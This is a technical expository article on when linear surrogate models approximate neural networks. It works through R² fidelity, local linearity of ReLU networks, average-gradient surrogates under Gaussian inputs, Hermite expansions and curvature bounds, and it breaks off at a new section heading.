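# When linear surrogate models approximate the behaviour of neural networks

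## What it means for a linear map to approximate a network

A linear surrogate is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, used in place of a neural network or part of one. Neural networks are nonlinear functions, often with billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by looking at those parameters how an output will respond to a change in input. A linear map's response can be read directly from its matrix, because each entry is the amount one output changes when one input increases by one unit. Researchers use linear surrogates to explain single predictions, to look for information inside language models, and to prove theorems about training. The approximation ranges from almost exact to worthless, and people who report that a network "is linear" often mean quite different things.

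### A network without its activation functions

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every number separately. Layer *l* computes

x_l = σ(W_l x_{l−1} + b_l),

where σ is the activation function and x₀ is the input. Training adjusts the weights and biases and leaves σ alone. The commonest σ is ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which turns negative numbers into zero and lets positive ones through. The older sigmoid and tanh functions are S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends.

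Gilbert Strang's textbook chapter *The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* works through a small case. Three measurements go in, a 4 by 3 matrix and four biases turn them into four sums, ReLU clips the negative sums, and a 1 by 4 matrix combines what remains into one output. Now take ReLU out. The two layers become

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

and the product W₂W₁ is a single row of three numbers. The sixteen entries of the two matrices have collapsed into three, plus one constant, and a hundred more layers would collapse in the same way. Fleuret, in *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, makes the same point about any activation function of the form "multiply and add": the network would be "an affine mapping with a peculiar parametrization". (Mathematicians say "affine" for a linear map with an added constant. Here "linear" includes the constant unless stated otherwise.)

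In a network of this kind, all the nonlinearity comes from σ, so the network's distance from a linear map depends on how far σ departs from a straight line over the inputs it receives. The online textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* notes that sigmoid and tanh approach a straight line near zero. For example, tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, while tanh(2) is only 0.964. A tanh network is therefore nearly linear, whatever its depth, if the inputs to its tanh units all stay small. ReLU, by contrast, has a single kink at zero and is exactly linear on either side of it.

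### Fidelity, with three points worked by hand

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the network's outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines the best linear surrogate as the affine function with the smallest mean squared difference from the network over a distribution of inputs, and grades it by explained variance (a quantity Eshbaugh renames the linearity score):

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the surrogate) / (variance of the network's output).

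Suppose the network is a single ReLU neuron and the inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The table compares the neuron with two surrogates, the least-squares line and the tangent line at x = 1.

| Input x | Network: ReLU(x) | Best line: x/2 + 1/3 | Error | Tangent at x = 1: x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |

The best line's squared errors are 1/36, 4/36 and 1/36, with mean 1/18. The network's outputs have mean 1/3 and variance 2/9, so R² = 1 − (1/18)/(2/9) = 0.75. A perfect match would score 1, and a surrogate that always gave the network's average output would score 0. The tangent line has a mean squared error of 1/3 and scores −0.5, so it fits these three inputs worse than the constant surrogate does.

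A high R² can make a surrogate seem somewhat more accurate than it is, because R² is based on squared errors. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times the output's standard deviation, which is half a standard deviation when R² is 0.75 and still a tenth when R² is 0.99.

This calculation does not use the correct answers. If they were 1, 0 and 1, the network would be wrong about the input −1, but the best line's fidelity would still be 0.75. Eshbaugh separates the linearity of a network from the linearity of its data for the same reason. A network can learn a nearly linear function from highly nonlinear data, or a nonlinear function from data that lie along a line.

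### What "linear" can mean

The 0.75 above is for an approximation that is linear in the network's inputs. It uses the same matrix and constant for every input, and its error is averaged over the whole input distribution.

The tangent line belongs to a claim about linearity near one input. It is exact for every positive x, and its failure at −1 does not count against it if nobody proposed to use it there. ReLU networks make the gap between the two claims very wide. For a given input each hidden neuron is either on or off, and *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes the consequence: drop the neurons that are off, multiply the weights along the remaining paths, and the result is a linear model that agrees with the network throughout the region where the same neurons stay on. Another region has another model. Strang's chapter counts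 the regions. With N neurons in one hidden layer and m inputs there are at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, m)

of them, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. The little network with four neurons and three inputs can have 15. Thirty neurons on thirty inputs can have 2³⁰, about a billion. Such a network is exactly linear near almost every input, and yet there may be no single linear map that describes it even roughly. The title of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) should be read in this local sense: the matrix that reproduces a language model's prediction on one text is a different matrix on the next.

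A third claim concerns the weights. Take the one-weight network tanh(wx) and expand it to first order around w = 1:

tanh(x) + (w − 1) · x · (1 − tanh²x).

The linearized network is linear in the weights w, but it can have any shape as a function of the input x, and it is usually about as nonlinear in x as the original network. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains why under the heading "Linear does not mean simple". At the weights around which one expands, the linearized network equals the full network on every input, so it is just as complicated a function of the input. The expansion simplifies training, which changes the weights, but it doesn't help identify which input features drove a prediction.

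Then there is linearity after a change of coordinates. Squaring a positive number is not linear, but in logarithms it is, because log(x²) = 2 log x: take the logarithm, multiply by 2, undo the logarithm. Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, build networks on this pattern,

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks that play the part of the logarithm. They argue that linearity was never absolute in the first place, since the definition refers to a way of adding and scaling vectors, and one may choose another way. (In the logarithm example the new "addition" of u and v is the ordinary product uv.) The claim is correct, and it is also much weaker than it sounds to someone who expects a readable matrix, because the nonlinearity has moved into g_x and g_y and is still there.

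### What a claim has to specify

To check a claim that a linear map approximates a network, we need to know what the map replaces, on which inputs, how error is measured, and how accurate the map is claimed to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on statistics to arrive at a similar list. It treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate model, specified by the questions the surrogate must answer, the class of surrogates allowed, and a measure of discrepancy. The "residual risk" is the error of the best surrogate in the class. For affine maps and squared error, the residual risk divided by the variance of the network's output is 1 − R².

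A linear map can replace a whole network, one layer, or several consecutive layers. It can also replace a relation, such as a language model's step from a country to its capital. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which replaces every layer after a chosen one with a single matrix. The matrix is the average of the model's first derivatives over a thousand prompts and over positions in the text. The researchers use it to list the words that an internal state inclines the model to produce, though they call the lens an imperfect tool.

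How well a linear map fits a network depends on the inputs, as the single ReLU neuron shows. Its best linear fit has an R² of 1 on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, but 0.75 on −1, 0 and 1. On −2, −1 and 0, R² is undefined because the neuron's output is constant and so has zero variance. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove more generally that if the network lies outside the class of surrogates, any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood has a maximum error in some other neighbourhood that is at least the distance between the network and the class. They conclude that it is futile to ask for the best linear explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

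Different error measures can give the same surrogate quite different scores. *s-LIME* (2022) uses R². *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a set radius. *Petal-X* (2024), which fits linear surrogates to a formula for cardiovascular risk rather than a neural network, uses Spearman's correlation, which compares only how two models rank the cases. On these measures, the best line in the table scores 0.75, 0.24 and 0.87. If the network's output is multiplied by ten and the line is refitted, the root mean squared error rises to 2.4 but the other two scores don't change. Han and colleagues also consider an error that compares slopes instead of values. That error can be zero even when all the surrogate's outputs are off by the same constant.

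There is no general threshold for how accurate a surrogate must be. *Petal-X* judged its surrogate by whether it did about as well as the printed score charts for the same formula. This seems a sensible approach because it ties the threshold to a use. For example, a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.99 can still pick the wrong class when two scores are nearly tied.

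### Where linear summaries are in use

A linear model is appealing because a reader can break its prediction down into a sum of features times weights. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) presents this as the prime example of readability. Several popular tools bring that readability to systems that lack it. LIME fits a linear model to a network's outputs around one input. Attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each input feature a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Han and colleagues show that eight such methods, including these three, all amount to fitting a linear model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use.

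Attribution scores can be misread as the terms of a linear model of the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that Integrated Gradients is linear in the attributions and not in the input. For the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), the method gives each feature a score of 1/2 at the input (1, 1), and the scores correctly add up to the output, 1. Doubling x₁ raises the output to 2, but a linear model with these scores as its terms would predict 1.5.

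A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal states to predict some property of the input. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer contributes. A probe learns to match labels that come from outside the network, so its accuracy shows that a linear map can extract the property from the internal states, but doesn't measure fidelity in the sense above. *The Dead Salmons* warns against reporting this accuracy as evidence that the network computes the property. It reports that a probe trained on a language model with random weights still beats chance at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

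Companies now rely on probes in products, but a probe's accuracy, like a surrogate's fidelity, depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic runs probes on the tool outputs its models read, to catch planted instructions, but that linear probes trained the standard way flag most harmless text that resembles such instructions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which also covers nonlinear probes, reports that the work informed the misuse probes in Gemini and that existing designs fail when inputs shift from short to long. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a decision threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts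 the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful.

### Eigenvalues, singular values and five matrices

Most theorems about linear surrogates state their conditions in terms of the spectrum of some matrix, meaning either its eigenvalues or its singular values. These can differ, as they do for the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which sends the vector (x, y) to (3x, 4x + 5y).

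An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. M sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so its eigenvalues are 5 and 3. Other vectors change direction, and some grow by a factor of more than 5. M sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which increases its length from √2 to √90, a factor of √45 or about 6.71. It sends (1, −1) to (3, −1), a factor of √5 or about 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of M, and they are the largest and smallest factors by which M scales the length of any nonzero vector. The largest singular value of a matrix is its spectral norm.

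The eigenvalues of M describe what happens when it is applied repeatedly, with a typical vector eventually growing fivefold per step. Singular values describe how much a single application can stretch or shrink a vector, so they are more useful for tracking how errors travel through a network. If a surrogate for an earlier layer is off by a vector of length 0.1, multiplying by M can turn that into an error of length 0.671. Every matrix has singular values, but only square matrices have eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

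Five matrices recur in the theory:

- The Jacobian holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and is the matrix of the best linear surrogate very close to one input.
- The input Hessian holds the second derivatives of one output with respect to the inputs, and measures how quickly that local surrogate goes wrong as one moves away.
- The weight Hessian holds second derivatives with respect to the weights, either of an output or of the training loss.
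- A kernel matrix has one row and one column per data point, and each entry is a similarity score for a pair of points.
- The covariance matrix has one row and one column per input feature, and its eigenvalues are the variances of the data along its principal directions.

The last three are symmetric, and so is the input Hessian. The covariance matrix depends only on the inputs, not on the network, and it appears directly in the formula for the best linear surrogate on a given distribution.

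## Theory: the best linear surrogate on a given distribution, and its error

Take a network f with a single output, and a distribution of inputs x with mean μ and covariance matrix C. A linear surrogate βᵀx + α has mean squared error

E[(f(x) − βᵀx − α)²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. This is a quadratic function of β and α, so its minimum lies where its derivatives vanish. The derivative in α vanishes when the surrogate and the network have the same average output. The derivative in β vanishes when Cβ equals Cov(x, f(x)), the list of covariances between each input and the output. So

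β = C⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)) and α = E[f(x)] − βᵀμ.

This is ordinary linear regression, with the network's outputs in place of measured data. It works for any distribution with finite variances and an invertible C. A network with many outputs needs one regression per output. For the single ReLU neuron on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the input variance is 2/3 and the covariance with the output is 1/3, which gives the slope of 1/2 found earlier.

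The best linear surrogate's error is uncorrelated with every input, so the output variance is the sum of βᵀCβ, which the surrogate reproduces, and the variance of the error. R² is βᵀCβ divided by the output variance.

A surrogate with a high R² can still have inaccurate coefficients. If β moves a distance δ from its optimum along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ, the mean squared error grows by δ²λ. In a direction where the inputs have a variance of only 0.0001, a coefficient that is off by 1 adds just 0.0001 to the error. If λ is zero, C has no inverse and infinitely many surrogates achieve the minimum error.

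### Gaussian inputs: the slope is the average gradient

The regression formula treats the network as a black box. For Gaussian inputs there is a second formula, which uses the network's derivatives, and it comes from Stein's lemma. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) gives the lemma for a standard normal vector x (independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1):

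E[g(x)x] = E[∇g(x)],

provided that both averages exist and are finite. In one dimension the proof is an integration by parts. The standard normal density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −xφ(x), so the integral of g(x)·xφ(x) is minus the integral of g(x)φ′(x), which equals the integral of g′(x)φ(x).

The lemma allows g to have kinks but not jumps. For example, a step function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x has zero derivative everywhere except at the jump, but its covariance with x is 0.399. The lemma applies to ReLU, which has only a kink.

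For Gaussian inputs with covariance C, the lemma becomes Cov(x, f(x)) = C·E[∇f(x)]. Put this into the regression formula and C cancels:

β = E[∇f(x)].

The slope β of the best linear surrogate is the gradient of the network f, averaged over the inputs. This holds at any depth, because the argument does not depend on f's internal structure. For a network with multiple outputs, β is the average Jacobian.

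The average gradient is guaranteed to match the slope of the best linear fit when the inputs are Gaussian, but the two can differ for other distributions. Suppose half of a ReLU neuron's inputs are in a tight cluster around −1 and half are in a tight cluster around 3. The gradient is 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second, so it averages 0.5. But the outputs are about 0 and 3, so the best line rises about 3 units over a distance of 4, a slope of about 0.75. The average gradient misses how the function changes between the clusters. The same limitation applies to the Jacobian lens, which averages a language model's derivatives over prompts. That average would be the least-squares map if the model's internal states were Gaussian, but it may not be otherwise.

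### A closed form for one hidden layer

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, turn these formulas into explicit expressions for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

If x is Gaussian, then so is the input to each hidden unit, because it is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables plus a constant. Write m for its mean and s for its standard deviation; both follow directly from μ, C and the unit's weights. The gradient of the network is W₂, times the diagonal matrix of the units' derivatives, times W₁. Only the middle matrix varies with the input, so the average is

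β = W₂GW₁,

where G is diagonal and holds each unit's average derivative E[σ′]. The surrogate is the original network with every activation function replaced by multiplication by a fixed gain (and a suitable constant).

For ReLU the gain is Φ(m/s), the probability that the unit is on, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The unit's average output, which goes into the constant α, is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the standard normal density. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021), a paper on recovering a network's weights from examples, derives the same slope differently. For standard normal inputs and weight vectors of length 1, the slope is the sum over units of output weight times Φ(bias) times weight vector.

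Belrose and Rigg also treat GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as xΦ(x). With t = m/√(1 + s²), their expression for the gain simplifies to

Φ(t) + φ(t)·m/(1 + s²)^(3/2).

Other activation functions need a one-dimensional numerical integral for each unit, which is cheap.

Many recent language models use gated linear units in place of the plain hidden layer. A gated unit computes σ(y)·z, where y = w·x + b and z = v·x + c are two different weighted sums of the same input. By the product rule, its average gradient is

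E[σ′(y)z]·w + E[σ(y)]·v.

Belrose and Rigg evaluate averages of this kind by splitting z into a constant, a multiple of y, and a remainder independent of y, which leaves only one-dimensional integrals over y. Gating can make a linear surrogate fail even when the unit has no activation function. If σ is the identity, the unit computes the product yz. When y and z both have mean zero, the average gradient of this product is zero, and the best linear surrogate is a constant with an R² of 0.

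Two formulas in the paper need correcting before use. The one that applies Stein's lemma to a hidden unit has E[σ(y)x] on the left-hand side, which is correct only when the inputs have mean zero; in general it should be the covariance of σ(y) and x. The two-variable case of the theorem for gated units multiplies α₁α₂ by Cov(ε₁, ε₂), but the two terms should be added. As printed, the formula would make the average product of two independent variables zero whatever their means.

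Real inputs are rarely Gaussian. Belrose and Rigg defend the assumption because the Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and covariance, so a surrogate fitted to it can't pick up accidents of a particular dataset. They concede that it won't suit every application. An R² computed under this assumption applies only to Gaussian inputs, and the R² on real inputs has to be computed from real inputs. As a compromise, they used a mixture of several Gaussians for images of handwritten digits. Stein's lemma still gives the covariance between input and output within each component. The covariance between the components' mean inputs and mean outputs then adds what the average gradient misses, as in the example with clusters at −1 and 3.

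The closed form also holds only for one hidden layer. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the next layer's inputs aren't Gaussian. For a deep network, the surrogate's slope is still the network's average Jacobian, but one has to estimate that average by sampling.

*NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) derives explicit polynomials for networks of any depth by replacing each activation function with its Taylor expansion around 0 and multiplying out layer by layer. The expansion doesn't depend on the input distribution. For a tanh unit with standard normal input, the first-order Taylor expansion is the line y = x, with an R² of 0.54, while the least-squares line has a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.93. For ReLU, the expansion doesn't exist because ReLU has no derivative at 0.

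### Splitting a function by degree

R² says how much a linear surrogate misses, but not what kind of thing it misses. For Gaussian inputs the Hermite expansion fills this in. It is a way of writing a function as a constant, plus a linear part, plus a quadratic part, and so on, such that the parts do not correlate with one another. Ordinary powers won't do: for a standard normal x, the correlation between x and x³ is 0.77. The Hermite polynomials are the powers with these overlaps subtracted and the variance scaled to 1. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) lists the first of them:

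h₀ = 1, h₁ = x, h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (x³ − 3x)/√6.

Any function f with finite variance is a sum of cₖhₖ(x) with coefficients cₖ = E[f(x)hₖ(x)], and its variance is c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + … The best linear surrogate is c₀ + c₁x, because adding any of the later terms to the target cannot change a regression on x. Therefore

R² = c₁² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …),

the degree-1 share of the variance. With several inputs, one multiplies Hermite polynomials of the separate inputs together and adds up their degrees. Gaussian inputs with some other mean and covariance can first be shifted and rescaled to standard normal ones. That change of variables turns linear surrogates into linear surrogates and leaves R² alone.

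For a standard normal input x, ReLU's linear coefficient is E[x·ReLU(x)], which equals 1/2 because it counts x² only when x is positive, giving half of E[x²] = 1. ReLU(x)² also averages 1/2, and the mean of ReLU(x) is 1/√(2π), so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.341. Hence R² = 0.25/0.341, about 0.73. Most of the remaining variance is quadratic. Degree 2 accounts for 23% of the total, degree 4 for about 2%, and all higher degrees together for 1.4%. Odd degrees above 1 contribute nothing because ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 and |x| is even. Because ReLU has a kink at zero, the even coefficients shrink slowly, in proportion to k^(−5/4) according to *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024).

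A bias moves the input away from ReLU's kink and can change R² greatly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives ReLU's Hermite coefficients for any input mean and variance. The table shows the result for a unit whose input has standard deviation 1.

| Mean of the unit's input | Slope (probability that the unit is on) | Output variance | R² |
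|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.068 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.751 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.960 | 0.99 |

A ReLU unit that is nearly always on is nearly linear. One that is nearly always off has a poor R², but its output barely varies, so it may contribute little to the total error in a network with many units. R² depends on the ratio of the input's mean to its standard deviation, so shrinking the inputs around the kink does not improve R². A unit whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 still has an R² of 0.73.

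### Averaging many units

A network's output is a weighted sum of many units, and the sum can be much more linear than its terms. This follows from a rule about correlated Gaussian variables, which *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) takes from Ryan O'Donnell's textbook on Boolean functions. If two standard normal variables have correlation ρ, their degree-k Hermite polynomials have correlation ρᵏ, and polynomials of different degree have correlation zero. So a weak correlation between the inputs of two units carries over to the linear parts of their outputs but almost vanishes in the higher-degree parts. For two ReLU units, *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives the average product of the outputs as 1/(2π) + ρ/4, plus terms in even powers of ρ.

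Now average N such units, with every pair of inputs correlated at ρ. The degree-k part of the average has variance

cₖ²·(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρᵏ).

With ρ = 0.1 and N very large, only the ρᵏ term is left. Degree 1 contributes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, degree 2 contributes 0.0796 × 0.01, or about 0.0008, and the remaining degrees add less than a millionth in total. R² is therefore 0.025/0.0258, or about 0.97. It is 0.83 with ten units, 0.94 with a hundred, and close to this limit with a thousand.

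The inputs would correlate like this if, for example, each unit received √0.1 times a shared signal plus √0.9 times its own private noise. Averaging over many units removes the noise and leaves a function of the shared signal alone, which is ReLU blurred by noise three times as large as the signal. The blur smooths out the kink, and the signal is too weak to move far along the resulting curve, so the curve is almost straight over the range the signal covers. Mathematicians call this blurring the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck semigroup. Han and Li (2026) state in *High-Order Talagrand and Eldan–Gross Inequalities via Besov-Type Variance Functionals* that it multiplies the degree-k part of a Hermite expansion by e^(−kt), where t measures the amount of blur. In the example e^(−t) is √0.1, so squaring the multiplier gives the factor 0.1ᵏ in the variance.

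The correlation is essential here, which I think is easy to miss... 

If ρ is zero, averaging shrinks every degree by the same factor 1/N, and R² stays at 0.73 however many units there are. The signs of the output weights matter just as much. If ρ stays at 0.1 but the network adds half of the units and subtracts the other half, the shared part cancels and R² is 0.71 for any number of units, slightly worse than for one unit.

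Two units are enough for the extreme case. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) uses the identity

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The two ReLU units receive z and −z, which have correlation −1, so adding their outputs cancels the odd-degree terms and reinforces the even-degree ones. The sum is |z|, whose linear part is zero, so its best linear surrogate on a standard normal input is the constant 0.80, with an R² of 0. A network with the same hidden layer that subtracts the second unit instead of adding it computes z itself, so its best linear surrogate has an R² of 1.

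### A bound from curvature

The calculations so far need the network's Hermite coefficients, which nobody has for a large trained network. Second derivatives are easier to obtain, and for smooth functions they bound the error of the best linear surrogate.

Write Vₖ for the variance of the degree-k part of f, with standard normal inputs. The derivative of hₖ is √k·hₖ₋₁, so differentiating once multiplies the degree-k variance by k, and differentiating again multiplies it by k − 1. Summed over all inputs, this gives

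E‖∇f‖² = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …

E‖H‖² = 2V₂ + 6V₃ + 12V₄ + …

where H is the input Hessian and ‖H‖² its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of its entries (or, equally, of its eigenvalues). The first line is at least V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …, the variance of f. That is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality: a function's variance is at most its average squared gradient. In the second line every coefficient is at least 2, and the variance that the linear surrogate leaves unexplained is V₂ + V₃ + … Therefore

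unexplained variance ≤ ½ E‖H‖².

Han and Li prove a family of inequalities that includes these as its first- and second-order cases, with an extra factor that can make them stronger. Their version includes the ½ in the definition of the Hessian's squared norm.

For Gaussian inputs with covariance C, rescaling to standard normal inputs replaces H by C^(1/2)HC^(1/2). In coordinates along the eigenvectors of C, with variances λᵢ, the bound becomes

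unexplained variance ≤ ½ E[Σᵢⱼ λᵢλⱼHᵢⱼ²].

Strong curvature in a direction where the inputs hardly vary adds little error. If the Hessian is constant, doubling the standard deviation of every input multiplies the bound by sixteen.

The function f(x) = x + 0.1x² shows the effect. Its second derivative is 0.2 everywhere. If x has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the linear term has variance s² and the quadratic term 0.02s⁴, and the bound also comes to ½ × 0.04 × s⁴ = 0.02s⁴, since it is exact for quadratics. So

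R² = 1/(1 + 0.02s²),

which is 0.98 for s = 1 and 0.33 for s = 10. The function hasn't changed between the two cases, and neither has its curvature.

The bound does not cover ReLU, because Han and Li require second derivatives, in a generalized sense, with a finite average square. ReLU's second derivative in that sense is an infinitely narrow spike at zero, and the average of its square is infinite. ReLU's ordinary second derivative is 0 away from zero, so using it in the formula would wrongly imply that ReLU is linear, when the surrogate leaves a variance of 0.091 unexplained. GELU is smooth, so the bound applies. On a standard normal input, it allows an unexplained variance of up to 0.138, and the actual value is 0.096. GELU's R² is 0.72, nearly the same as ReLU's, so the kink makes the bound inapplicable without making ReLU much less linear.

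The first derivative is enough to bound the error for ReLU networks. The variance of the gradient, summed over its entries, is E‖∇f‖² minus the squared norm of the average gradient. This equals 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …, so the unexplained variance, V₂ + V₃ + …, is at most half of it. For a single ReLU, the gradient is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25. The unexplained variance is therefore at most 0.125, and R² is at least 0.63.

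Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, defines a measure of nonlinearity using similar quantities. The squared coefficient is the average squared Jacobian, weighted by the input covariance, divided by the output variance. It equals 1 for a linear map. Philipp proves that for Gaussian inputs a network's squared coefficient is R² plus (1 − R²) times the squared coefficient of the surrogate's error, and that the error's squared coefficient is at least 2. Therefore 1 − R² is at most the network's squared coefficient minus 1. For ReLU the squared coefficient is 0.5/0.341, or 1.47, which guarantees only that R² is at least 0.53. This bound is weaker than the one from the variance of the gradient, but the coefficient is a single number that takes little computation for any network.

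### Why the Jacobian's singular values are not enough

Researchers often report the singular values of a network's Jacobian, and call the Jacobian well-conditioned when the largest and smallest are of similar size. This is useful to know for training, because it means that signals neither explode nor vanish as they pass through the layers, but it does not imply that the network is nearly linear. For example, the derivative of |x| has size 1 at every input except zero, so it is perfectly conditioned, yet the best linear surrogate for |x| is a constant when inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

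The same happens in any number of dimensions. If a network replaces each of its n inputs with its absolute value, the Jacobian at almost every input is a diagonal matrix of ones and minus ones, so all its singular values are 1. But the signs differ between regions, and on standard normal inputs the Jacobian averages to the zero matrix, so the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.

For standard normal inputs, the average squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is the squared norm of the average Jacobian plus the total variance of the Jacobian's entries. The best linear surrogate has an output variance equal to the first term, and the output variance it fails to explain is at most half the second term. For the absolute-value network, the two terms are 0 and n. For the linear map M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), they are 50 and 0, so the surrogate matches M exactly, even though M, with singular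 values 6.71 and 2.24, is less well-conditioned than the absolute-value network.

A linear surrogate can still be accurate when the Jacobian varies a lot. The derivative of x + 0.01 sin(1000x) swings between −9 and 11, so the bound from the variance of the gradient is useless here. But the ripple is tiny and the average derivative is 1, so the line y = x has an R² of 0.99995. The tangent at a single input would approximate the function badly over the same distribution.

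## Theory: random feedforward networks on high-dimensional data

A sum of many ReLU units can be much more linear than a single unit if the units' inputs are weakly correlated and the output weights don't cancel the shared part. Weak correlations arise naturally when the data have many dimensions.

If two vectors each have d independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product is a sum of d terms with random signs, so its typical size is √d. The inner product of either vector with itself is about d. Dividing by d gives a similarity of about 1/√d between different vectors and about 1 between a vector and itself. For d = 1,000, these are about 0.03 and 1. A smooth function of these similarities therefore only has inputs close to 0 or close to 1, and it is nearly linear within each of these narrow ranges.

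### Why a kernel matrix becomes linear

A kernel method predicts the output for a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the n training inputs. The similarities among the training inputs form the n by n kernel matrix. A very wide hidden layer with random weights w defines a kernel whose value for inputs x and x′ is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over w.

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied matrices M with entries f(xᵢ·xⱼ/d), where n and d grow in proportion. He assumed that:

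- each input is C^(1/2)y, where the entries of y are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments;
- the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix C stays bounded, and the average eigenvalue approaches a limit τ;
- f has three continuous derivatives near 0 and one near τ.

Under these conditions the spectral norm of M − K goes to zero in probability, where

K = [f(0) + f″(0)·tr(C²)/(2d²)]·11ᵀ + f′(0)·XXᵀ/d + υI.

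Here 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones, X holds one input per row, and υ = f(τ) − f(0) − τf′(0). Only the linear kernel XXᵀ remains, apart from a constant and a multiple of the identity. The behaviour of f between 0 and τ has no effect.

The proof starts by Taylor-expanding each entry. Off the diagonal, the similarity t is about 1/√d, so the linear term f′(0)t is of order 1/√d, the quadratic term f″(0)t²/2 is of order 1/d, and the cubic term is smaller still. On the diagonal, t is about τ, and υ is f(τ) minus the constant and linear terms.

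The terms after the linear one can't be dropped just because their entries are small, since many small entries can add up to a matrix with a large spectral norm. For example, the linear term's entries are only about 0.03 when d = 1,000, but with C = I and n = d, the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d reach 4. The signs of the entries also matter. A 10,000 by 10,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.0001 has a spectral norm of 1, but giving the entries random signs (keeping the matrix symmetric) reduces the norm to about 0.02.

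The quadratic term contains both sorts of error. Squares are never negative, so its entries have a positive average, which adds up over the matrix and which El Karoui therefore keeps as the extra constant in K. After he subtracts that average, the remaining entries vary in sign. Their Frobenius norm still doesn't vanish, so he needs a finer argument, and he shows that the expected sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues goes to zero. (For a sense of how both can be true, imagine n eigenvalues of size 1/√n. Their squares add up to 1 and their fourth powers to 1/n.)

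Closeness in spectral norm matters because it limits how far any eigenvalue can move and keeps the eigenvectors of well-separated eigenvalues close. El Karoui's example is kernel principal component analysis, a method for finding curved structure in data. Under his conditions, it may do no more than ordinary linear principal component analysis, "despite appearances to the contrary".

The kernel of a random ReLU layer depends on the lengths of the inputs as well as on their inner product. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) extends the theorem to kernels of this type. For inputs of length √d and weight vectors of length 1, the approximation is

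K ≈ 0.159·11ᵀ + 0.25·XXᵀ/d + 0.091·I,

up to a term of order 1/d in the constant. These three coefficients are the squared mean of a single ReLU unit, the variance of its linear part, and the variance that its best linear surrogate leaves unexplained. So the nonlinear part of the unit survives, but only on the diagonal, where it looks like independent noise attached to each training example.

### Gaussian equivalence: linear signal plus noise

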